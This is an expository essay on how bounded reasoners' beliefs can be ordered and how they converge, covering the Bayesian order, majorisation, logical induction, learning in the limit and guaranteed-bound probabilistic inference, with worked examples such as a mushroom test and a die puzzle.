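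In the 1990s, the computer scientists William Rounds and Guo-Qiang Zhang adapted default logic to domains. A reasoner starts from a state of firm information and repeatedly adds the conclusions of default rules, as long as they are consistent with the state she ends in. That final state, called an extension, always lies above the firm information, so default reasoning moves beliefs upward. But the map from firm information to extensions is not monotone. For example, "weekday" lies below "weekday, closed for repairs", but the extension of "weekday" includes "open", which contradicts the higher state.

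*Default reasoning over domains and concept hierarchies* builds on a logic for algebraic domains, in which the compact states form a basis. A clause in this logic is a finite set of compact states, and a state satisfies the clause if it lies at or above one of them. Satisfying a clause is therefore a Scott-open property, so a state that satisfies a clause still satisfies it as information increases. The paper adds default negation, which expresses that something is not known. Further information can make such a statement false but never make it true.

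There may be several extensions, or none. If one rule is that museums open on weekdays and another is that they close on public holidays, a weekday holiday has one extension in which they are open and another in which they are closed. A rule for concluding "closed" whenever "open" is consistent can leave no extension, because it undermines itself, much as the Probabilistic Liar does. Default rules let a reasoner reach conclusions from little evidence, but they do not always save time. *Complexity of Non-Monotonic Logics* reports that deciding whether an extension exists is complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ, which contains NP and is probably larger.

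### Orders on the distributions themselves

The curator's exact credences are incomparable partly because the stochastic order makes every ordinary distribution maximal. Her step from 0.5 to 0.8 might count as a gain under an order that placed uncertain distributions below confident ones.

Coecke and Martin (2002) introduced the Bayesian order on probability distributions. For two outcomes, (1/2, 1/2) is the bottom element, and a distribution rises as it moves towards certainty of either outcome. Coecke and Martin state in *Partiality in physics* that this is the only partial order with (1/2, 1/2) at the bottom in which any mixture of a lower and a higher distribution lies between them.

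For more outcomes, the definition is recursive. Suppose two observers learn that a particular outcome did not occur, so they remove it and rescale their remaining probabilities. If one observer knew less than the other before, she should still know less afterwards. So x ⊑ y when, for every outcome that both can remove, the rescaled x lies below the rescaled y. Equivalently, the outcomes can be listed so that neither distribution increases along the list and the ratio of each probability to the next is at least as large in y as in x. For example, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) lies below (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), because the ratios are about 1.7 and 1.5 in the first and 2 and 3 in the second.

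The Bayesian order is a dcpo but not a continuous domain. If y gives two outcomes equal positive probabilities, every x below y also gives them equal probabilities. Any state way below (1/2, 1/2, 0) therefore gives the first two outcomes equal probability. But (1/2, 1/2, 0) lies below (1, 0, 0), which is the supremum of the states (1 − 2ε, ε, ε) as ε shrinks to 0. A state way below (1/2, 1/2, 0) must lie below one of these, so it also gives the last two outcomes equal probability. Only the uniform distribution meets both conditions, so no other state can approximate (1/2, 1/2, 0). Coecke and Martin therefore use a weaker notion of approximation, which considers only directed sets whose supremum is exactly the state being approximated.

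#### Measuring how much information a state contains

An order compares states without measuring how far apart they are. Keye Martin's measurements add numbers to the order. A measurement μ is a Scott-continuous map from a domain to the nonnegative numbers, ordered so that smaller numbers are higher. It must also ensure that if μ(x) = 0 and x has some Scott-open property, then every state below x with a small enough measure has the property too. The length of an interval is a measurement, so if [r, r] has a Scott-open property, every short enough interval containing r has it too. A state with measure 0 has no uncertainty left and is maximal.

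Coecke and Martin prove that Shannon entropy is a measurement on the Bayesian order, so a belief's entropy falls whenever the belief rises in that order. The entropy of a distribution, in bits, is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. It is 1 bit for (0.5, 0.5) and about 0.47 bits for (0.9, 0.1).

Abramsky points out that Martin's theory also covers processes that always move upward but are not monotone, such as finding a number by repeatedly halving an interval. If the number is 0.4, halving takes [0, 1] to [0, 0.5] and the narrower [0.1, 1] to [0.1, 0.55], which is not contained in [0, 0.5]. The ascent argument would therefore not need monotonicity if each step of learning moved beliefs upward.

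#### Orders that disagree

Distributions over three or more outcomes can be ordered by information in several reasonable ways. van de Wetering (2016), in *Ordering information on distributions*, compares two orders that meet the same basic axioms but contradict each other. One divides each distribution by its largest probability and treats smaller ratios as more informative. The other divides by the smallest positive probability and treats larger ratios as more informative. For (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), dividing by the largest gives (1, 0.67, 0.33) and (1, 0.33, 0.33), so the second distribution is higher. Dividing by the smallest gives (3, 2, 1) and (3, 1, 1), so the first is higher. *Entailment Relations on Distributions* (2016) adds that many orders of this kind do not agree with entropy either.

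Majorisation is an older way to compare distributions, which economists used for income inequality. One distribution majorises another if, for every k, its k largest probabilities add up to at least as much. *Bounded rational decision-making from elementary computations that reduce uncertainty* (Gottwald and Braun, 2019) builds a theory of decisions on it. An elementary computation in this theory moves probability from a less likely option to a more likely one, and one distribution contains less uncertainty than another if such moves, together with relabelling of the options, turn the second into the first. This test is stricter than comparing entropies because it requires Σ f(pᵢ) to be at least as large for every continuous convex function f, not only for the one that defines entropy. Some pairs are therefore incomparable, such as (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) and (2/5, 2/5, 1/5), where the first has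 the larger top probability but the second has the larger sum of its top two.

Gottwald and Braun also define uncertainty relative to a prior. They divide the possibilities into cells that are equally likely under the prior and compare distributions over those cells. For a prior of (0.9, 0.1), nine cells belong to the first outcome and one to the second. The prior is then uniform over the ten cells, so it becomes the bottom element.

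### A surprising observation

A forager is 0.9 confident that a mushroom is edible. She applies a chemical test that turns blue for 10% of edible mushrooms and 90% of poisonous ones. It turns blue, and her credence falls to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.09) = 0.5. A second, independent test on another piece also turns blue, and her credence falls to 0.1.

| Order | From 0.9 to 0.5 | From 0.5 to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
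| Stochastic order | incomparable | incomparable |
| Bayesian order | down to the bottom | up |
| Majorisation | down to the bottom | up, level with 0.9 |
| Majorisation relative to the prior | up from the bottom | up |

The forager has learned something important from the first test, but the Bayesian order and majorisation both place her new belief at the bottom, as if she knew nothing. Both orders compare beliefs by how settled they are, regardless of how much evidence supports them. Majorisation also treats her final belief as equivalent to her first, because it ignores which outcome has which probability.

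Both steps go up relative to the prior. However, the prior lies below every other distribution, so any first change would count as a gain, even one caused by misreading the colour. Later steps can also go down. If the second test had not turned blue, her credence would have returned to 0.9, the bottom element, and she would have been lower after two tests than after one. Resetting the prior after each test would make every step go up, but each in a different ordering, so the steps would not form a chain.

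Gottwald and Braun prove a theorem that explains when the ascent continues. For a decision-maker with prior q, utility U and limited processing resources, the best distribution over options is proportional to q(x)e^{βU(x)}, where β grows with the available resources. As β grows, this distribution rises relative to q. Bayes' rule has the same form, with β equal to the number of observations and U equal to the average log-likelihood per observation. If every test turns blue, U stays the same and the forager's belief keeps rising. If the results vary, U changes with each one and the theorem no longer applies. The ascent therefore describes deliberation better than learning, because in deliberation the utilities are fixed while the agent works out what to choose.

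#### Gains on average

Entropy does fall on average. Before the first test, the forager's entropy is 0.47 bits. The test turns blue with probability 0.18, which would raise her entropy to 1 bit. Otherwise her credence rises to about 0.988 and her entropy falls to about 0.095 bits. The expected entropy is 0.18 × 1 + 0.82 × 0.095, or about 0.26 bits. For any observation, expected entropy after conditioning never exceeds the original entropy.

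Gottwald and Braun report a related result from a simulation. Their Bayesian learner started from a uniform prior, and its distributions, averaged over data sets, contained less and less uncertainty as the number of observations grew. With a confident prior, the average distribution can instead contain more uncertainty after learning. If the mushroom is poisonous, the forager's average credence that it is edible falls from 0.9 to 0.1 × 0.988 + 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.55, after one test. She has moved towards the truth, but (0.55, 0.45) contains more uncertainty than (0.9, 0.1).

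Learning always moves a belief upward if the evidence agrees with what the reasoner already favours. *Ordering states and channels based on positive Bayesian evidence* (van de Wetering, 2017) uses this idea to define an order. Evidence is positive if the reasoner's most likely outcome also makes the evidence most likely. Updating on it cannot raise any other outcome's probability relative to the favourite's. Conversely, positive evidence can lead from a belief x to any belief y in which none of these ratios is higher, so x ⊑ y exactly when xᵢ/max x ≥ yᵢ/max y for every i. Unlike the Bayesian order, this one is a continuous domain. The blue test fails the condition because the ratio of "poisonous" to "edible" rises from 1/9 to 1. But a reasoner who updates only on positive evidence ignores the evidence that would correct her.

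Hack and colleagues require only that the outputs of a process form a directed set, which allows occasional setbacks. In the Bayesian order, credences of 0.5, 0.8, 0.6, 0.9, 0.7, 0.95, … that keep reaching new highs and approach 1 meet this condition, and their supremum is certainty. The condition fails if the reasoner's credence ever crosses 0.5. The forager's beliefs do not form a directed set, because nothing lies above both 0.9 and 0.1. If her credence later settles on one side of 0.5, her beliefs from that point on may form a directed set, but she cannot tell at any finite stage whether she has reached that point.

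## How beliefs of bounded agents converge

The beliefs of the forager and of the reasoner in the coin-tossing game can both converge, but in different senses. Only the reasoner knows at every stage how far she could still be from the answer.

The reasoner in the game has a rising chain of sound bounds, meaning intervals that all contain the true value. This kind of convergence requires a fixed target and an error-free calculation. Theories of learning must allow for evidence that first supports a claim and then counts against it, and they provide only part of this guarantee.

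### Convergence to the truth and merging of opinions

Suppose a reasoner has a prior over infinite binary sequences, sees one digit at a time and conditionalizes. A theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1949 implies that, for any hypothesis about the sequence, her prior gives probability 1 to her credence converging to 1 if the hypothesis is true and to 0 if it is false. The proof uses the fact that her present credence is always the average of the credences she may have later, weighted by her own probabilities. A bounded quantity with this property converges with probability 1. Its limit is her credence given the whole sequence, and the whole sequence determines whether the hypothesis is true.

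In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a related theorem about two reasoners. Suppose Quinn gives probability 0 to every event that Petra gives probability 0. Then Quinn gives probability 1 to their opinions merging, meaning that the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event shrinks to 0.

For example, a coin's chance of heads is either 0.2 or 0.7, and Petra gives credence 0.1 to the higher chance while Quinn gives it 0.9. Their probabilities of heads on the next toss are 0.25 and 0.65. After seven heads in ten tosses, these become about 0.69 and 0.70. Rosa, who is certain that the chance is 0.2, predicts heads with probability 0.2 forever, because conditioning never raises her credence of 0 in the higher chance.

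Doob's theorem guarantees convergence to the truth only according to the reasoner's own prior. If the coin's chance of heads is 0.9, Petra and Quinn both become nearly certain that it is 0.7. They agree, and they cannot tell from their credences that both are wrong. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) gives sufficient conditions for beliefs to converge even when all the hypotheses are false.

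For a reasoner with a computable prior, the sequences that guarantee convergence to the truth are exactly the algorithmically random ones, which pass every suitable algorithmic test of being typical for the prior. This is an earlier result of Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, and their 2025 paper *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents* builds on it. Suppose the prior treats the digits as fair coin tosses, and the sequence is the binary expansion of π. The prior gives this sequence probability 0, so the reasoner's credence that she is reading π stays at 0, and she predicts each new digit with probability 1/2 forever.

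### Learning in the limit

A learner who may change her mind doesn't need a prior. In 1967 E. Mark Gold studied learners who announce a conjecture after every observation. Such a learner identifies the truth in the limit if her conjectures eventually settle on the correct answer. Suppose she knows that a binary sequence contains finitely many 1s and wants to know how many. If she always conjectures the number she has seen so far, she will be right from the last 1 onwards, although she can never tell whether another 1 is to come.

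Topological learning theory, which Kevin Kelly and others developed, describes exactly how much this adds. Without risk of error, a learner can verify only the open hypotheses, which here come from the Scott-open sets of strings. A hypothesis is verifiable in the limit if some method settles on it exactly when it is true. The hypotheses verifiable in the limit are the countable unions of locally closed sets, where a locally closed set is the intersection of an open set and a closed one.

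- "Contains exactly one 1" is locally closed, because "contains a 1" is open and "does not contain two 1s" is closed. The learner needs at most two changes of mind, from no to yes and back to no.
- "Contains finitely many 1s" is the union, over every k, of "contains exactly k 1s". She can verify it in the limit by answering yes after every 0 and no after every 1.
- "Contains infinitely many 1s" is not verifiable even in the limit.

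To see why the last hypothesis fails, suppose some method could verify it. An adversary feeds the method 1s until it outputs yes, which must happen eventually because the sequence could continue with 1s forever. The adversary then feeds it 0s until it stops outputting yes, which must also happen because the sequence could continue with 0s forever. Repeating this gives a sequence with infinitely many 1s on which the method never settles.

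To reach a hypothesis that is not open, a learner may therefore have to change its mind. In *On the Solvability of Inductive Problems* (2016), Alexandru Baltag, Nina Gierasimczuk and Sonja Smets prove that conditioning in the style of AGM, the standard theory of belief revision, can solve every problem that any method can solve in the limit. Genin and Kelly extend the topological picture to random samples by allowing a small chance of error. The statistically verifiable hypotheses are again the open sets, now in a topology on distributions. For example, a learner can verify in this sense that the chance of heads is above 0.5. It can't verify that the chance is exactly 0.5, though it can still settle on that hypothesis in the limit.

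Learning in the limit also extends what machines can do. In 1965 Gold and Hilary Putnam separately studied programs that may revise their output finitely often. Such a program can guess that another program never halts, then change its guess if the other program halts. Its guess is eventually correct after at most one change, even though no program can decide whether an arbitrary program halts.

Putnam argued in 1963 that no computable rule can learn to predict every computable sequence. For any such rule, we can compute a sequence in which each digit is the opposite of the rule's prediction. In *Mechanical Turkeys*, Belot examines two strategies for extrapolating a sequence drawn from a countable family of possibilities: Bayesian learning and learning by enumeration, which lists the possibilities and predicts with the earliest one that fits the data. Both always work for agents with no computational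 limits, but they are severely limited for computable agents, even on some families that computable agents can learn by other methods.

### Logical induction

None of these results helps a reasoner who has all the evidence but lacks the time to work out what it implies. The rules of arithmetic determine every digit of π, so an ordinary probability distribution must give each true statement about those digits probability 1. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that gives unproved sentences intermediate probabilities and revises those probabilities daily, while a slow theorem prover proves more sentences.

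The algorithm treats a probability as a market price. A share in a sentence is worth 1 if the sentence is true and 0 otherwise. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. For instance, if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 0.5 forever, a trader could buy a share every day and gain 0.5 per share once the proof appeared. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no trader with a strategy computable in polynomial time can exploit.

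To find such prices, the algorithm lists all efficient traders, gives each a limited budget and a small weight, and combines their orders. It then looks for prices at which the combined order gains almost nothing, whichever sentences turn out to be true. These prices exist because every trader's order must be continuous in the ordinary sense, so that a small change in price causes only a small change in the order. Without this requirement, a version of the Probabilistic Liar that refers to its own price would have no stable price, because a trader could buy whenever the price is below 0.5 and sell otherwise.

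Inexploitability makes the price of each sentence converge, since a price that kept swinging between 0.4 and 0.6 would let a trader buy low and sell high forever. It also makes the limiting prices a coherent probability distribution, even over sentences that have no proof or disproof. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that a market that paid only for proved sentences would merely estimate whether a proof exists. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by valuing holdings in every assignment of truth values consistent with what the theorem prover has shown. Suppose the prover has shown "A or B" but can never prove either sentence alone. A trader who buys ten shares of A at 0.2 and ten of B at 0.3 pays 5 for holdings worth at least 10.

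A theorem's price can also be close to 1 before its proof is found. If an efficient program generates a sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n converges to 1, however long the proofs are. But no computable function gives a day after which the price of each provable sentence must stay above a threshold such as 0.99. Garrabrant and colleagues show that if computable deadlines existed for every such threshold, a program could use them to decide which sentences have proofs, which is impossible.

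| Kind of convergence | What it guarantees | Main assumption | Can the agent tell how close she is? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising chain of sound bounds | Every bound is correct | A fixed target and a correct calculation | Yes, from the width |
| Bayesian convergence | Credence reaches the truth with prior probability 1 | A countably additive prior that does not exclude the truth | Only by trusting her prior |
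| Learning in the limit | Finitely many changes of mind, then the truth | A suitable set of possibilities | Not in general |
| Logical induction | Prices converge and no efficient trader exploits them | A consistent theory | No computable deadline |

### A far digit of π

Suppose a reasoner has to bet today on whether a particular digit of π is a 7, but the digit is too far out for her to compute in time. Her sound bounds on the truth value of "the digit is a 7" stay at [0, 1] until the computation ends, because the truth value is either 0 or 1 and any narrower interval would exclude one of them. For example, [0, 0.9] excludes 1, so using it would amount to claiming that the digit is not a 7. When the computation ends, the interval jumps to [0, 0] or [1, 1].

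A logical inductor can settle near 0.1 long before that. Suppose we choose digits at positions that grow extremely fast, and that no efficient method, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out an infinite selection of these digits in which the frequency of 7s differs from 1/10. Then the price of "the nth of these digits is a 7" on day n converges to 0.1. If the price were at most 0.07 infinitely often, a trader could buy on those days and gain at least 0.03 per share on average. Each sentence's price moves to 0 or 1 once the theorem prover proves or disproves it.

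The estimate of 0.1 is useful for betting. Suppose someone offers to buy a thousand tickets at 0.2 each, where each ticket pays 1 if a different far digit is a 7. A reasoner who uses only the interval [0, 1] and values bets by their worst case declines, because she could lose 800. A reasoner who estimates 0.1 for each digit sells the tickets, collects 200 and expects to pay out about 100.

But the guarantee covers only the long run, so the price could still be 0.9 for the digit she has to bet on today. She also cannot tell whether the market has already learned the pattern. In the interval domain, an exact answer refines [0, 1], but a move from 0.1 to 0 or 1 is not a refinement because the values are incomparable. She gains a usable number but gives up a claim that holds at every stage.

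Sound bounds are more informative when the question has parts that she can finish separately. Suppose she wants to know the proportion of 7s in a block of 1,000 digits and has found 38 among the 400 digits she has computed. The proportion must lie between 38/1,000 and 638/1,000 whatever the other 600 digits are, so these bounds require no assumption about randomness.

### Stopping a calculation early

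This example contains the best argument for approximation from below. If the reasoner is interrupted after 400 digits, her answer is incomplete but correct. Sampling methods and markets also give a number when interrupted, but that number alone does not bound the error. Researchers have tested approximation from below on probabilistic programs, which describe a random process and some evidence about it. The posterior distributions of these programs are often too hard to compute exactly.

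Beutner, Ong and Zaiser (2022), in *Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming*, run a program on intervals instead of random numbers. Each run produces an interval of possible results and an interval of weights, which measure how well the run fits the evidence. For a lower bound on the probability that the result lies in a set U, they count only the runs whose results certainly lie in U, each at its lowest weight. For the upper bound, they count every run whose result might lie in U, each at its highest weight.

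They prove that the bounds are always correct and that, for programs that halt with probability 1 and meet some further conditions, finer intervals bring the bounds as close together as desired. One condition limits how often a program may reuse a random value, because interval arithmetic treats each use as if it could have a different value. If x lies in [0.2, 0.3], interval arithmetic gives [−0.1, 0.1] for x − x, although the answer is always 0.

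Their tool, GuBPI, handled a problem on which two standard sampling methods disagreed. The problem is to infer how far from home a lost pedestrian started. He starts at a random distance of up to 3 km and walks random distances of up to 1 km in either direction until he gets home. His step counter, which has a typical error of 0.1 km, shows a total of 1.1 km. In 84 minutes, GuBPI found bounds that ruled out the answer from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a widely used sampling method, and were consistent with the answer from importance sampling. A statistical test of the faulty sampler was still inconclusive after 32 hours.

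On 18 other queries, GuBPI was usually slower than an older tool but often gave much tighter bounds. For one probability it gave [0.868, 0.967] in 27 seconds, while the older tool gave [0.440, 3.096] in 4 seconds. For some queries, the two tools' intervals did not even overlap, so at least one tool was wrong. A simulation with a million samples agreed with GuBPI. The proof of correctness covers the method but not the code, so a reasoner who relies on the bounds also has to trust the code.

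Zaiser, Murawski and Ong (2024), in *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops*, study programs whose loops may repeat any number of times. In one of their examples, someone throws a die until it shows 6, and every throw turns out to be even. The expected number of throws is then 1.5. Longer games are more likely to include an odd number, so seeing only even numbers makes a short game more likely. Many people answer 3, as if the die had only the faces 2, 4 and 6.

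After two throws, the probability is 2/3 that an odd number has appeared, 1/6 that the game ended on the first throw, 1/18 that it ended on the second, and 1/9 that it is still undecided. By the event-pair formula for conditional probability, the probability that the game took one throw, given that no odd number appears, is at least (1/6)/(1 − 2/3) = 1/2. Zaiser and colleagues derive an upper bound of 5/4, which is useless because it exceeds 1. It counts the undecided mass both as one-throw games and as games with an odd number. Their lower bounds give a better upper bound. The probability of two throws is at least (1/18)/(1/3) = 1/6, so the probability of one throw is at most 5/6. The exact value is 2/3. After ten throws, the undecided mass is only about 0.00002.

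The undecided mass, however small, gives no upper bound on the expected number of throws, because the undecided games might be extremely long. Zaiser and colleagues therefore search for a distribution that bounds the program's state from above and shrinks by at least a fixed factor with each pass through the loop, which also limits the probability of long games. Their tool, Diabolo, took 0.15 seconds to bound the expected number of throws between 1.499 and 1.501.

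Diabolo found such distributions for 37 of 43 benchmark programs (86%), each within three seconds. For five of the others no such distribution exists, and Diabolo ran out of time on the last. The researchers wrote 14 of the benchmarks and left out programs that their language could not express, so 86% is not a success rate for probabilistic programs in general. The bounds also vary in quality. For a random walk in three dimensions, Diabolo placed the expected value between 9.4 and about 685,000, an interval that is sound but too wide to inform most decisions.

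### What bounded agents can be asked to do

The information order ranks a finer approximation higher but does not record any extra time and memory needed to compute it. Suppose a reasoner divides the range of each of ten quantities into eight intervals. This gives 8¹⁰, or about a billion, boxes to check, and halving every interval multiplies that number by 1,024. GuBPI's running time also rose sharply with dimension in practice. On a one-dimensional mixture model, GuBPI took 39 seconds to detect a sampler's mistake, while the statistical test took an hour. With two dimensions, GuBPI took four hours and the test took an hour and a half.

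Lopez-Wild (2026), in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, reviews a dispute between the philosophers Jennifer Carr and David Thorstad over whether a theory of rational belief should account for agents' limits. Carr objects that theories of bounded rationality have no principled way to choose which limits excuse an agent. Thorstad replies that the relevant limits are those of an agent's fixed cognitive architecture, such as the capacity of working memory, so what is rational varies from one agent to another. Lopez-Wild proposes a middle course, which requires only that an agent's beliefs and rules be computable and sets aside time, memory and noise. On this view, no real agent is obliged to follow a rule that no program can follow even in principle, though this does not mean that agents ought to break it. Conditionalization is an example, since it is not always computable.

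Lopez-Wild applies this standard to countable additivity, the requirement that the probability of a countable union of disjoint events equal the sum of their probabilities. The usual proofs of the theorems of Doob and of Blackwell and Dubins depend on it. Some philosophers reject it because it rules out a fair lottery over the whole numbers, which would give every finite set probability 0 and the set of all numbers probability 1. Lopez-Wild proves that no program can compute such probabilities if it learns about a set through a growing list of facts. After reading that a set contains 1, 2, …, m, the program must eventually print a number near 1, because the set may contain every number. But the next fact may be that the set contains nothing else, which would make the correct answer 0.

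The lottery fails here because its probability jumps in the limit, which is also why it is not a continuous valuation. However, the result depends on how the program receives its input. If we consider only finite sets and sets that omit finitely many numbers, and label each set with its type, a program can compute the lottery's probabilities by reading the labels. The theorem therefore limits agents who learn about a set bit by bit, as observers usually do, but it does not show that every finitely additive belief is uncomputable.

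Computability is also too weak a limit for the reasoner who is unsure of a far digit of π. A program can compute every digit of π, so this standard would still require her to know the answer today. Limiting beliefs to the computable elements of a domain has the same problem. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) instead limits the running time in advance, so that a method must give its probability for the Nth sentence within a number of steps that depends on N. A method passes the paper's test if it learns the right frequency for claims about numbers too large to compute, such as the claim that a number's first digit is 1, for which Benford's law suggests about 0.30. The later paper *Logical Induction* limits its traders to polynomial time but describes its own algorithm as impractical.

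Convergence in the order also comes with no general rate, and neither do the other three kinds of convergence. We have to derive a rate from the particular calculation. In the die puzzle, each throw divides the undecided mass by three, so we can work out beforehand how many throws a given accuracy requires. Zaiser and colleagues prove that, for every program to which their second method applies, the error falls at least exponentially as they unroll the loops further.

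Choosing which calculation to run is harder. Suppose a reasoner has an hour to decide whether to pay 0.4 for a ticket that pays 1 if some event happens, and she knows only that the event's probability is between 0.3 and 0.6. She has time to run either a program that can raise the lower bound or one that can reduce the upper bound. If the probability is really 0.55, she should run the first, since only a lower bound above 0.4 would justify buying. If it is 0.32, she should run the second, but she can't choose between the programs from her current bounds alone because both values lie within them.

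To choose well, she needs to estimate what each program will find, and a logical inductor assigns prices to questions of this kind. Garrabrant and colleagues note that their algorithm does not choose which questions to work on. But she could use its prices to choose a calculation, and then keep only the sound bounds that the calculation produces. A bad price would then waste her hour, but it would not give her a false bound.
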